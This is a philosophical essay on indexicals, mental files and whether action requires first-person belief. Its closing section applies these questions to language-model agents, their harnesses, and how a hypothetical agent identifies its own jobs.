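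Recanati calls all files indexical because a file's relation to its object fixes its reference. Derek Ball, in *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* (2015), accepts this use of the word but doubts that it describes an important feature of the mind. He calls some files practically indexical, such as those for "that" and "you", because their reference often changes even within one thinker. On Recanati's theory, lasting files such as the one on Cicero depend on more basic files, many of which are practically indexical. Ball argues that a system could do without practically indexical files.

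He compares two ways for a computer to store information about different times. The computer has a timer that advances a counter at each tick.

| Occasion | Design with a NOW file | Design with names only |
|---|---|---|
| At each tick | Create a lasting file, copy the contents of NOW into it, and empty NOW | Create a lasting file labelled with the new count |
| When news about the present arrives | Store it in NOW | Store it in the file with the highest number |

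Both designs keep correct records, but no file in the second one changes what it refers to. If a user asks for `temperature(now)`, the second computer looks in the file with the highest number. The word "now" works as a pointer to that file and has no file of its own. Ball thinks a computer with a satellite receiver could treat places the same way, with files labelled by coordinates. He then asks what evidence there is that people aren't built like this.

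The familiar puzzles do not show that there are different types of file. A person can learn something from "That guy is François Recanati", but this shows only that she had two files. Recanati can redescribe the second computer as having a NOW file, which it converts into a lasting file at each tick. He had answered a similar objection from David Papineau in a similar way, and *Perceptual concepts* (Recanati 2013) uses non-basic files to explain how a thinker keeps track of an object after the original context has gone. Ball replies that the two descriptions then lead to the same predictions. He tries to separate them with a case in which someone sees a grey bird, wrongly remembers it as one that ate a fish last Tuesday, and hears from a friend, who is watching a third bird, that it is a fulmar. A defender of either description can accommodate any answer about which bird the file refers to.

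The SELF file is a special case because it isn't practically indexical. Anna's SELF file refers to Anna all her life, so its behaviour gives no reason to call it anything but a name. But the case of the copied Millikan in the berry patch gives different results depending on whether the file is a name or rests on identity. On Recanati's theory, a lasting file that draws on several things refers to its dominant source of information, which can change with the purpose at hand. If the copy's self-concept were an ordinary lasting file, it would refer to the original when the copy thought about growing up in Philadelphia, and to the copy when she thought about the bear. If she then concluded that someone born in Philadelphia was in danger from a bear, the file might refer to nobody. If the file rests on identity, it refers to the copy throughout, which seems the better result. A defender of names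 could stipulate that this one name refers to whoever has it, but that brings back the relation that names were supposed to replace.

Ball's computer also needs something to pick out the file with the highest number. As with Cassie's NOW register, removing the indexical file leaves a pointer that performs the file's function.

### Whether a computation can use an indexical

In an unpublished draft from 2010, Ball had raised a more direct problem for anyone who thinks the mind works like a computer. A computer processes symbols by their form, so it treats two symbols with the same form alike. But two uses of an indexical can have the same form and refer to different things. A mind that stored "That is a cat" and later "That is a dog" would therefore conclude that something is both a cat and a dog. People rarely make this mistake. We could prevent it by attaching a time to each use, but then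 the symbols would have different forms, each with a fixed reference, and would no longer be indexicals.

Hamilton Fairley (2021), in *De Se Attitudes and Computation*, published in *Theoria*, sets out the problem as three claims that seem inconsistent:

1. First-person thoughts are essential.
2. They are indexical, with a character in Kaplan's sense.
3. Computations respond only to a symbol's form.

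He keeps all three by denying that the whole mind is computational. Following Jerry Fodor, he holds that specialized parts of the mind compute, while a general part draws on whatever is relevant. Fodor argued that relevance can't depend on form alone, because a belief can be relevant to one hypothesis and irrelevant to another without changing form. Hamilton Fairley assigns the reference of "I" to this general part. He also rejects replacing "I" with a mental name, since a name can fail to refer and its bearer can be forgotten, whereas a mental "I" seems guaranteed to refer.

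The argument that first-person thoughts need a non-computational part of the mind, which would mean no ordinary program could have them, isn't convincing. Hamilton Fairley notes that "I" would not produce errors like the one about the cat and the dog, since it always has the same reference within one mind. He still thinks that a computation would have to take the context into account. But it would need the context only to work out the reference, and on Recanati's theory it doesn't have to do that, because identity fixes the reference of the SELF file without the thinker representing that relation. The worry is more serious for "that" and "now", and for the rescue robots that pooled their memories, where one system had to handle symbols of the same form with different references.

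### Filing without files

Other critics, including Goodman and Gray (2022), accept that people sort their information by object but doubt that this requires files. *Mental Filing Systems* (Clarke 2022), published in *Ergo*, replies to them. In Clarke's example, Lucy knows a dog called Honey and hears that Honey hates going out in the rain. She concludes that at least one dog hates the rain. She doesn't need a premise that Honey the dog is the Honey who hates the rain, but if she had known the dog only as "H", she would need the premise that H is Honey. Philosophers call inferring without such a premise trading on identity. Some inferences must work this way, because an identity premise is useless unless the thinker already treats its terms as the ones in her other premises.

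Recanati says that Lucy may make the inference because both pieces of information are in one file. Goodman and Gray say that she may make it because the two representations are coordinated, and that this coordination depends on her epistemic links to the dog. They argue that once we have the links and the coordination, the file explains nothing more.

Clarke replies that the question of whether Lucy may make the inference arises only if she is disposed to make it, and that something in her must cause this disposition. Whatever causes it is a file if it has an item, an open-ended collection of predicates, and an association that makes the thinker apply them all to one thing. A folder in a cabinet has this structure, and a database can too. By this standard, Cassie's node B1 is a file, because all the propositions about Cassie share it.

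The reply seems right about what causes the inferences, but it defends less than Recanati wanted. Clarke's files ensure that the predicates go together, whichever object the predicates are about, but the files do not themselves represent anything. Something else then has to explain why one of Anna's files is about Anna, and identity remains a good candidate.

### What the thinker is identical with

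Identity fixes a reference only if it is clear what the thinker is. *The polysemy of "I"* (2026), in the February issue of *Mind & Language*, challenges the assumption that a person's first-person thoughts all attach to one stable object. Such a thought may attach to its bearer, the agent, the bearer of perception or a body, among other things. The paper argues that these do not form a unity, so we can't assume a single self behind them. It analyses "I" in terms of mental files that are themselves polysemous, with several related senses.

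In everyday life, the candidates for what "I" refers to are hard to tell apart. When Anna thinks "I am muddy" and "I am deciding what to do", we can say that one person is muddy and is deciding, even if she is muddy because of her body and deciding because of her mind. People also say "I'm parked outside" without confusing themselves with their cars, so what makes a sentence true can change without changing what "I" refers to. But in machines, the candidates can be physically separate. If a process on a server in one city controls a robot in another, "You are overheating" could be about either, and the right response may be to slow the program down or to move the robot into the shade.

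### A record for process 4121

Recanati's conditions on a SELF file are specific enough to apply to a program. It would need:

1. a record that can take any kind of information about the system, and whose entries the program can combine;
2. at least one channel that can carry information only about the system, and that leads into the record without an identity premise;
3. a reference that depends on which system is using the record, not on a stored name;
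4. a way to link the record to what the program learns about the same system from elsewhere.

Suppose a monitoring program keeps a database with one row for each running process, and process 4121 can read it. Row 4121 is about process 4121, but it is only a record of a process known by its number, like the newspaper's report on Anna Berg. Process 4121 might read that row and use it the same way it uses the others.

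Process 4121 can also write to the row itself. On Linux it can read its memory use from `/proc/self/status`, which the operating system resolves to the status of whichever process opens it. The process then calls `getpid` to find its row and stores the figure there. The figure may soon be out of date, but it can't belong to another process. This is a simple form of immunity to error through misidentification. If the process forks, the copy reads its own figure and stores it in row 4122. If the copy instead used the number stored in `me`, it would enter its own memory use in the original's row, making the same mistake as the man with the broken arm beside him.

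The row must also be deleted when the process ends, or a later process with the same number may find it and treat the earlier process's history as its own. Even then, a row with fixed columns for memory and processor time would be at most a proto-file. To have the equivalent of a conceptual file, the process would have to be able to add that an administrator has complained about process 4121, and combine this with its memory use to work out why.

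So a database record does not qualify just because its key is the number of the running process. A record with all four features would meet the theory's conditions on information and reference. Whether the process would then have first-person thoughts depends on whether it has thoughts at all, since Recanati explains what makes a thought first-personal and assumes there is already a thinker. His conditions also concern how information gets into the file more than how it is used. Perry's self-notion had to motivate actions as well, and Gareth Evans, whom Hamilton Fairley cites, required a thinker to know how to act on thoughts about herself. A record with all four features would not meet these further requirements if, like the process number in the log, it had no effect on what the process did.

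## The case that action needs no first-person belief, from 2013

Process 4121 could keep a record that met all of Recanati's conditions and never act on it. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that, conversely, an agent could act on its beliefs without having any first-person ones. Millikan had already denied that action requires indexical thoughts, but she still held that each thinker has a special inner name for itself.

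Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue against what they call the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, that impersonal action explanations, which cite no first-person beliefs or desires, are necessarily incomplete because they lack an indexical component. In their main example, François ducks under a table just in time to avoid a bullet. A defender of the claim would accept the personal explanation below and reject the impersonal one.

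| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot François | Someone is about to shoot François |
| Belief | I am François | |
| Inferred belief | Someone is about to shoot me | |
| Desire | That nobody shoot me | That nobody shoot François |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, nobody will shoot me | If François ducks under the table, nobody will shoot him |
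| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

Cappelen and Dever hold that the impersonal explanation could be complete, and that François could duck without any first-person thoughts, even about the legs he moves. Since the claim they attack covers every possible action, a single possible exception would refute it. Such an exception would not show whether people normally rely on first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever suspect that much human action is impersonal, but they think answering that question requires research on the brain rather than armchair philosophy.

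Some impersonal explanations don't mention the agent. For example, Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger. He wants her to be safe, believes that she will be if the door is shut, and shuts it. He doesn't need to think that Nora is Herman's daughter, or anything else about Herman.

### Matching intentions with abilities

Suppose François's colleague Claire also believes that someone is about to shoot François and also wants him to survive. If the impersonal explanation is complete, it seems that she should duck too. The 2013 book dealt with this problem by means of the Action Inventory Model, which works as follows:

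1. An agent's third-person beliefs and desires produce third-person intentions, such as the intention that François duck.
2. Each agent has an inventory of the actions that he or she can perform.
3. The agent keeps comparing intentions with the inventory. When the agent notices a match, the action occurs.
4. An intention without a match stays idle.

François and Claire both intend that François duck, but only François has this action in his inventory, so only he ducks.

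Critics treated the model as a theory of how people act. Cappelen and Dever later called its presentation unfortunate and said they had meant it as a proof of concept. It describes one way action could work, and if action did work that way, impersonal explanations would be complete. They added several other ways it could work. In one, a god causes every bodily movement and sends François under the table as soon as François believes that François is in danger. A less helpful god might wait until François also believed "I am François". Another might wait until François *knew* that he was in danger, but nobody would infer from this that all action requires knowledge.

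In another of their cases, an absent-minded executive never keeps track of where anything is. When he wants a beer, his assistants find one and put it in his hand. If he is too distracted even to ask, they monitor his brain and respond to the desire directly.

One could object that the god or the assistants are the ones who act, and that they need first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that François and the executive would still act without such beliefs, which is all their argument requires. But this reply will persuade only readers who already agree that François acts when a god moves him. Cappelen and Dever's robot is a better test because it moves itself, with no hidden helper.

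### Robbie the robot

Cappelen and Dever build their robot, Robbie, in stages:

1. Robbie can rotate and move its limbs. An electric current along the right wire triggers each of these basic actions, and the programmers combine them into sequences such as "lift" and "walk".
2. Robbie uses cameras, microphones and satellite signals to build an objective map, with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. The map includes Robbie and its limbs. Robbie appears on it under the label R, in the same format as everything else.
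3. The programmers store a routine called "put book on table". It finds the book nearest to R, runs motions that close the gap between R and the book, brings a limb into contact with the book, and moves the book to the table.
4. Robbie receives goals in the form of target maps. It keeps comparing its current map with these, and when the two are similar enough, it acts to make the world fit the target.

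Cappelen and Dever concede that before stage 4 Robbie only carries out its programmers' commands. From stage 4 on, they see no reason to deny that it acts. Yet it represents itself as one object among many, and they find no sense in which it knows which object it is.

Lespérance and Levesque's robot ROB needed to know where a block was relative to **self**. Robbie has to calculate something similar. Suppose R is at (3,5), facing north, and the book is at (1,5). The routine has to calculate that the book is two squares to the left in order to send the right currents to the motors. A defender of first-person belief may say that this result is Robbie's indexical knowledge.

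Cappelen and Dever would call this the overrepresentation fallacy, the inference that if an agent's success depends on a relation to some object, the agent must mentally represent that object or relation. A baseball player catches a fly ball by running so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. He needs no beliefs about tangents, and no part of his brain needs to represent them, as long as something in the connection between his eyes and legs is sensitive to this rate. The example refutes the general inference, but Robbie's routine does more than respond to a relation, since it calculates a relative position and uses the result. This leaves open whether the calculation gives Robbie a first-person belief.

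### Apple

Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, also argue from companies:

1. Corporations do not have *de se* mental states.
2. Corporations can act.
3. Therefore *de se* mental states are not essential for action.

They support the first premise by applying four accounts of first-person states to Apple.

| What might make a state first-personal | What happens when we apply this to Apple |
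|---|---|
| It locates things in a space centred on the thinker | Apple may have no location, and doesn't arrange its information around one |
| It relates things to the agent's body, as when Perry moves his fingers to the buttons of a fax machine | Apple has no body, and what it can control keeps changing |
| It represents other things explicitly but leaves the thinker implicit | Nobody knows how to tell what Apple represents explicitly |
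| It comes from an inward source, such as introspection or the sense of posture | Apple may learn its own profits in a special way, but it could act just as well after reading them in the *Wall Street Journal* |

A company could even have a policy of never recording information about itself. It could still know which materials go into a phone, want its phones to sell, and buy the materials cheaply.

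The second premise fits the way people talk. They explain what Apple does by its reasons and blame it for acting unfairly, which they don't do with a refrigerator. We also can't always replace Apple's reasons with those of its members. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, every board member secretly wants to damage the company by raising the price of the iPhone. Each also believes that the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so each speaks and votes for a price cut. Apple then cuts the price to increase its profits, though no board member wanted lower prices or higher profits.

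A critic may reply that Apple does things but doesn't perform genuine actions, since it lacks something such as immediate knowledge of what it is doing or the feeling of doing it. Cappelen and Dever answer that these tests assume the difference they are supposed to establish. They add that if we discovered that each of us was a corporation, with a "hand division" whose staff pulled on our tendons, we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever acted.

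The newspaper example raises a further difficulty, because Samsung can read the same report of Apple's profits and will respond differently. Someone has to treat the report as news about the company whose costs he can cut, and an Apple manager does this because he believes "I work for Apple". Apple's action may therefore depend on first-person beliefs, even if those beliefs aren't Apple's own. But not every action by Apple has to depend on them. Cappelen and Dever imagine that all of Apple's members have died and that a program buys Yahoo when Yahoo's stock falls below a set price. The program needs no belief about which company it works for, as long as its orders go through Apple's account.

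### The unclaimed raffle prize

José Luis Bermúdez defended the claim in *Understanding "I"* (2017). As Cappelen and Dever set out his argument, it has three premises:

1. An explanation doesn't correctly reconstruct an agent's practical reasoning if an agent could have all the beliefs and desires in it and not perform the action.
2. Even an agent who has all the beliefs and desires in an impersonal explanation will not act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
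3. For any impersonal explanation, an agent could have all those beliefs and desires and also believe this.

It follows that impersonal explanations are always incomplete.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the second premise overlooks the case of Herman and the door. The explanation in that case doesn't refer to Herman, so he can't fail to recognize himself in it. They also reject the first premise, because explanations of action assume normal conditions. Alex's desire for water and her belief that there is some in her glass explain why she picks it up, even though she wouldn't have done so if someone had tied her to her chair. She also wouldn't have picked it up if she had believed that this would lead to the torture of everyone on earth, but we don't conclude that every explanation of drinking has to include a belief about torture.

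Bermúdez also asks why someone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that Alex has never considered whether lifting a glass might lead to torture, and she lifts it anyway. They think people are likewise built to use their limbs without first considering whose they are.

The answer is plausible for moving one's limbs but less so for cases like a raffle. Hardly anyone worries that lifting a glass will cause torture, but people often hear that ticket 512 has won without knowing who holds it. The holder may want the holder of ticket 512 to get the prize, and may believe that the holder will get it by walking to the desk. Even under normal conditions, he will stay in his seat until he looks at his ticket. Explaining why he then walks to the desk therefore seems to require the belief "I have ticket 512", or something that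 does the same job. But Bermúdez has to show that explaining any action requires such a belief or its equivalent, and the raffle doesn't show this for Herman's action.

### Same beliefs, different actions

Sceptics about first-person belief also have a reply to Perry's supermarket case. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, quotes a version from the 2013 book in which a shopper looks for Clark Kent to tell him that he is making a mess. The shopper keeps passing Superman, finally realizes that Superman is Clark Kent, and tells Superman to clean up. The shopper's behaviour changes as Perry's did, but he learns nothing about himself. Ofra Magidor, in "The Myth of the De Se" (2015), also noticed that Perry's argument doesn't depend on the belief being first-personal, and argued more generally that *de se* attitudes raise no special problem for theories of belief.

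Ninan agrees about the supermarket case and turns to another of Perry's cases, in which a bear is chasing Al while Betty watches. Neither of them is confused about who is who.

1. Al has a belief that he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants the bear to leave.
2. We predict that he will be motivated to roll up. The prediction relies on a general law that anyone with this belief and this desire will, other things being equal, be motivated to roll up.
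3. Suppose that what Al believes is true or false for everyone alike, and that others can believe it too. Betty can then share his belief, by believing that the bear will leave if *Al* rolls up.
4. Betty shares his desire too, but she has no motive to roll up.

So the law is false, and so is at least one of the assumptions that led to it. Ninan considers giving up the assumption that what Al believes is true or false for everyone alike. If Al instead believes a property, as Lewis proposed, Betty shares his belief only if she thinks that the bear will leave when *she* rolls up, and then she has a motive to roll up.

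A sceptic could raise a similar problem with ordinary names, but that one can be solved. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that it is in Elmira, so he will go to Elmira. Diane wants to visit Twain's grave too. She believes that Samuel Clemens's grave is in Elmira but that Twain's is in Poughkeepsie, so she will go to Poughkeepsie. If her belief about Clemens is the same as Carl's belief about Twain, the law fails again. But Ninan points out that we can deny this and say that Diane shares Carl's belief only if she also thinks of the writer as Twain. This reply doesn't help with Betty, because her belief gives her no reason to roll up whether she thinks of Al as "you", "Al" or "the man in the red hat".

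Cappelen and Dever had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They argued that both hikers have reason to bring about the action *Al rolls up*, but only Al can perform it. Rolling up in general is a type of action, and no theory predicts every type of action from beliefs and desires. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires needn't both do something dangerous. Cappelen and Dever predict the same action only for agents who share beliefs, desires *and* available actions.

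They add that we could group people by what they believe and want, ignoring which agent the beliefs and desires are about. If Al believes that a bear is chasing Al, and Zoe believes that a bear is chasing Zoe, the two count as alike. This comes close to the law that Ninan wants, but it also groups Perry at the mirror with Perry after his discovery, even though he looks in his cart only after the discovery. Cappelen and Dever could treat the mirror case as an abnormal confusion to which the law doesn't apply.

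Ninan sets aside the thesis that every action requires a first-person belief, because it has no obvious bearing on what the objects of belief are. Psychological laws about hikers and bears might have to refer to first-person beliefs even if Robbie could act without any.

Stephan Torre aims his objection at the Action Inventory Model itself. David's trousers catch fire and Susan sees it happen. David drops to the ground and rolls, and Susan runs for an extinguisher. According to the model, both may intend that David stop, drop and roll, but only David is able to do it. Torre therefore gives Susan the ability as well:

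1. Susan has the same impersonal beliefs and desires as David, so she also intends that David stop, drop and roll.
2. Unknown to her, a wireless link connects her neurons to David's motor cortex, so this action is in her inventory too.
3. The model therefore predicts that she will perform the action.
4. She doesn't.

Cappelen and Dever reject the natural answer that Susan doesn't believe she can do it, which would bring back a first-person belief. Their reason is that people sometimes do what they don't believe they can do, such as finish an ultramarathon. They then change the case so that David doesn't believe he can roll either. He rolls anyway and Susan still doesn't, although in their view the two now have the same first-person beliefs as well. If so, appealing to first-person beliefs doesn't explain the difference either. They suggest that habit explains it, since Susan has never practised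 moving David's body and so it doesn't occur to her to try.

But David and Susan don't seem to have the same first-person beliefs, since David still believes "My trousers are on fire" and Susan doesn't. To remove this difference, we could put David in the position of Kaplan's man at the reflecting glass, who believes only that *that* man's trousers are on fire. David would then probably stand and stare. The appeal to habit is more promising, but news about "David" will trigger a habit of moving his own body only if he connects that name with that body.

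"Indexicality and Action" argues more broadly that the Action Inventory Model explains no intentional bodily action. One argument for this is that François intends only that François duck, which is also what Claire intends. His inventory determines that his intention will produce a movement, but the inventory isn't part of what he intends. The model may therefore explain why his body goes under the table without explaining why he ducks on purpose.

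Cappelen and Dever's account of basic actions provides an answer. Someone can twitch a finger on purpose without having a plan for doing so or keeping track of where the finger is. If ducking is basic for François in the same way, his intention needs no further thought to guide it. However, the model has to match the intention that *François* duck with an entry in his inventory, so the entry must also carry the name "François". An amnesiac who could duck but didn't know that he was François would presumably have no entry under that name. The labels in the inventory would then have the same function as the missing belief "I am François".

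### Prosser's regress

Herman's explanation mentions only Nora, but he still has to get his hand to the door. Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, argues that doing so requires a special kind of representation. He agrees with much of the sceptics' case and holds that neither indexicality itself nor any special content is essential for action. He limits his own claim to a class of actions that people commonly perform, so a god who changed the world merely by describing the result might be an exception.

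Prosser imagines a creature that lives on a line and eats objects by shooting out its tongue when one is a metre away. To predict when this will happen, an observer would have to find out where the creature is and where the object is. The creature needs only the distance between them, which it could get from the time an echo takes to return. The creature's representation concerns its relation to the object, but the creature doesn't have to represent itself. Prosser calls such a representation first-person redundant. He writes R(S, o) for an ordinary representation that S stands in relation R to an object o, and R({S}, o) for a first-person redundant one.

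His argument is a regress:

1. To act on an object *o*, S must represent some relation R₁ in which she stands to *o*.
2. Suppose her representation is R₁(S, *o*), for example "The door is to S's left". Anyone could have this representation, and anyone who had only this could act on *o* only by first acting on S.
3. To act on S, she must represent some relation R₂ in which she stands to S. If this representation is R₂(S, S), anyone could have it too, and she needs yet another.
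4. The series ends only when she has a first-person redundant representation, such as "The door is to the left".

This would explain what Lewis's two gods lack, since for all their knowledge neither has a representation of this kind.

The charge of overrepresentation suggests the reply that the third step is false for Robbie. Robbie's map represents a relation between R and the book, and the routine then moves R by sending current to the motors. Robbie doesn't have to represent a relation between itself and R to do this, because the programmers have wired the routine to Robbie's own limbs. The regress can therefore end in a physical connection instead of another representation.

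Prosser could answer that before the motors run, the routine calculates "two squares to the left", which doesn't mention R. This looks like a first-person redundant representation, and his argument allows such representations to occur below the level of conscious thought, so Robbie would be an example of his doctrine. Prosser also uses "belief" for any state that helps to explain behaviour, so he could call this one a belief. Cappelen and Dever could call it a step in a routine. The two sides can agree on everything that happens inside Robbie, and neither needs to suppose that Robbie has a thought it would express with "I".

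Prosser thinks that in people such representations also occur in conscious thought, because people use them to deliberate. Someone may wonder whether to reach for a cup with her left or right hand, or whether she has to bend to get through a doorway. These examples support a claim about how people act, which is weaker than the claim Cappelen and Dever attacked.

### Acting at the right time

Morgan thinks beliefs about the present time make a stronger case than beliefs about oneself. For example, the impersonal explanation of François's action removes "I" but keeps "about to", which depends on the present as much as "now" does. If we replace "about to" with a clock time, François believes that someone will shoot François at 12:02 unless he ducks at 12:02, and like Perry's professor, he can believe this all morning without moving.

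On the Action Inventory Model, François can perform the action *François ducks at 12:02* only at 12:02, so his intention has no effect until then. But suppose his watch is two minutes slow and he ducks too late. He could have ducked at 12:02 but didn't, and the obvious explanation is that he believed it was only noon *now*. Since François knew who he was, a defender of Morgan's view doesn't need a case of mistaken identity.

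Cappelen and Dever could replace this belief with a mechanism, such as an alarm clock that sets off the ducking routine. A slow alarm would make François duck late without giving him a false belief about the present. Ismail's NOW register worked in a similar way. Robbie already contains a similar mechanism, because its routines read the current map. If it also stored earlier maps, it would need a pointer to the latest one, and that pointer would have to change with each new map while R stayed the same. Time therefore makes it harder to do without something that picks out the present, but that needn't be a belief.

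### Whether R is Robbie's self-concept

Robbie's map stores R in the same format as every other label, but R has a role that no other label has, because the programmers wrote it into the routines that drive Robbie's motors. Suppose a second robot, labelled S, is at (9,5). If someone swapped the labels R and S on Robbie's map, the routine would calculate the path to the book at (1,5) from (9,5), and Robbie would drive eight squares west instead of two, going past the book. If someone swapped the labels of two other robots, Robbie would fetch the book as before.

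This is half of what Perry required of a self-notion, that it guide actions which normally affect its owner. The other half is that it receive information from sources that are normally about its owner. R meets this requirement too if Robbie updates the map with a satellite receiver in its body that writes each reading under R, as JP-B4's receiver did under "JP-B4". R is then a self-notion, and in Millikan's terms an active name. It is a limited self-notion because Robbie, like the process that was filling the disk, responds only to the kinds of information for which someone has written a routine. Even so, it seems too strong to say that Robbie in no sense knows which object it is.

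Cappelen and Dever anticipate the suggestion that they have given Robbie first-person beliefs without noticing. They warn that if "first-personal" just means whatever kind of belief is enough to produce action, the claim they attack becomes true by definition, because any belief that produced an action would count as first-personal. They say the same about Apple. A company has *de se* states in this sense, but we learn nothing from that about how it represents itself, or whether it does.

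The warning doesn't apply to Perry's account, because a system could act without anything that plays the role he describes. Cappelen and Dever mention such a system. If some of Robbie's limbs stay in one place, it can act by tracking only the objects around it and responding when one reaches a certain location. Suppose its gripper is always at (4,2) and closes when the map shows a book there. The map needs no label for the robot or the gripper. If this robot also has goals and closing the gripper counts as an action, it acts without a self-notion and is a better counterexample than the Robbie that walks around.

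Prosser might say that "There is a book at (4,2)" is first-person redundant for this robot, since the robot uses it to respond to a book within reach. That would save his doctrine, but the doctrine would also seem to cover a mousetrap with a sensor, which brings it close to the triviality that Cappelen and Dever warn about. This robot can manage with so little only because its gripper never moves. If the gripper were on wheels, the robot would need either a label like R, to track the gripper's position, or a sensor on the gripper, to detect what was in front of it.

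## How a language-model agent's actions are tied to it, from 2022

Robbie could fetch a book without identifying itself as the one to move, because its programmers had connected its routines to its own motors. A language model has no motors. It takes in text as word-sized pieces, called tokens, and produces more tokens. Since about 2022, programmers have increasingly run such models inside a second program, the harness, which carries out the actions the model writes and adds the results to the text the model reads next. The model and its harness together make up a language-model agent. Such an agent can read files, send messages and stop other programs, and the harness determines in whose name it acts.

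### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to `README.md`.

1. The harness puts together a list of messages. Each has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. In falling order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A developer message explains which folders the agent may write to. A user message gives the working directory, `/Users/mbolin/code/codex5`, although the harness wrote it. The request for a diagram comes last.
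2. The harness adds descriptions of the tools the model can use. The shell tool, which runs commands, has fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. The model has to fill in only the command.
3. OpenAI's server turns all this into one sequence of tokens, and the model continues it. It writes a request to run `cat README.md`, which displays the file.
4. The harness runs the command. It adds the model's request and the command's output to the list, with the same identifier on both.
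5. The harness sends the whole list back to the model, which writes its next request. The turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead.

In Bolin's example, the model writes "I need to" in its reasoning and begins its last message with "I added a diagram". But its request to run `cat README.md` contains no "I", and the tool has no field where the model could put one. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models, which write requests for other code to run: "The model never runs anything on its own."

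Since the model keeps no memory between requests, it has to read what it did earlier from the list of messages. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool's result comes back in a message with the role "user", though no user wrote it. The message in which the model called the tool has the role "assistant". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, point out that everything in a model's context has the same form except for these role markers, so the markers distinguish the model's own messages from the rest. Every agent's transcript labels the agent's own messages with the same word, "assistant", just as all speakers refer to themselves with the same word, "I".

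### A message without a sender

Suppose two agents, agent-7 and agent-8, use the same model, and each writes this call:

`send_message(to="dana", text="The disk is nearly full")`

Dana receives one message from each agent. The calls are identical, but each harness sends its call with a different agent's credentials, such as an access token that identifies the account to the message service. The sender is an unarticulated constituent of the call. The model usually can't find the sender by reading the tool's code either. Anthropic explains that Claude receives only the tool's description and its results.

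Newer harnesses keep credentials further from the model's work. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, many older designs ran the agent and the code it wrote next to the credentials. Anthropic's newer design runs the harness outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the code runs. According to the software company Arcade, the access tokens stay in a vault and a separate program makes the authenticated calls for the agent. If an administrator replaces agent-7's token with agent-8's, agent-7's messages will come from agent-8's account, even if the model writes "This is agent-7" in every one.

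Signals that don't identify their sender can also arise without a designer. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), artificial agents that have to communicate about themselves develop tokens for their own states, and what a token refers to depends on which agent sends it. As with the DISK FULL signal, a receiver can't tell whose state the token concerns without knowing where it came from.

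An agent that looks for a self-pointer in the operating system may find one that points to something else. Codex's shell tool starts a new process to run a command. In a Unix shell, `$$` stands for the shell's own process number, so an agent that runs `echo $$` gets that shell's number, not its own. If it runs `kill $$`, the shell ends and the agent keeps running. The command `whoami` prints the name of the account that runs it, which in Bolin's example would presumably be the human user's, `mbolin`.

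### Agent-7 and the full disk

Suppose an administrator asks agent-7 to find out what is filling a shared disk. Yesterday agent-7 started a background job that records debugging data, and the job is still running. The transcript no longer shows this, because the harness has shortened it. (Codex also does this: when a conversation grows too long, it replaces the list of messages with a smaller one.) According to the logs, agent-7 writes 2 GB an hour, and a disk tool reports that 10 GB remain. If nothing else writes much, the disk will be full in

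10 GB ÷ 2 GB per hour = 5 hours.

The agent can send messages and call `stop_jobs()`, a tool that takes no arguments and ends the background jobs of whichever agent calls it. What happens next depends on how the designers connected the name "agent-7" to the agent. We compare four designs that use the same model.

If agent-7 isn't told its own name, the model works out that agent-7 will fill the disk in five hours and writes to agent-7, asking it to stop. Like Perry at the mirror, the agent has a true belief about the culprit but no reason to check its own jobs. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a system knows that certain systems should send users regular updates but sends none because it doesn't know it is one of them.

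The agent could still find out that it is agent-7. Its complaint to agent-7 will arrive in its own transcript as the message "You are filling the disk." It could also run an experiment, as Teller's robots did by stamping their feet. If it calls `stop_jobs()` and agent-7's log entries stop growing, that is good evidence. The job would otherwise write another third of a gigabyte in ten minutes, so the change would be easy to see.

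In the second design, the harness begins the transcript with "You are agent-7." The model can now recognize that log entries about agent-7 are about itself and call `stop_jobs()`. But suppose the administrator renames the agent "agent-12" and gives the name "agent-7" to a new agent. The old agent will ignore reports that agent-12 is filling the disk, and will stop its own jobs when the new agent-7 fills it. The copied process made the same kind of mistake with the number in `me`.

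The harness could correct an agent's name by appending a new message. Codex does this when the working directory changes mid-conversation, leaving the old message unchanged so that the server can reuse its earlier computation. The transcript would then contain both "You are agent-7" and "You are agent-12", and the model would have to go by the later one. It would also have to consider where such a sentence comes from. If agent-8 reads "You are agent-7" in agent-7's configuration file, it shouldn't conclude that it is agent-7.

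The third design has a tool, `my_name()`, that returns the caller's current name. The harness looks up which session the call came from, much as the operating system does for `getpid`. After the name change, the tool returns "agent-12", and a copy of the agent running in its own session gets the copy's name. However, the result goes into the transcript as ordinary text, so an agent that calls the tool at 11:00 and acts on the result at 13:00 is again relying on a stored name. To avoid this, the agent has to call the tool just before it acts. The tool also helps only if the model calls it.

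In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gives two conditions for a machine's statement about itself to be evidence for what it reports. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement, and the reported state must play a part in producing it. She applies these conditions to claims about consciousness, but they also apply to "I am agent-7" and help to distinguish the two designs. An agent with the fixed instruction will keep saying this after its name changes, because the statement depends on what someone typed that morning, while an agent with the lookup tool will give the new name.

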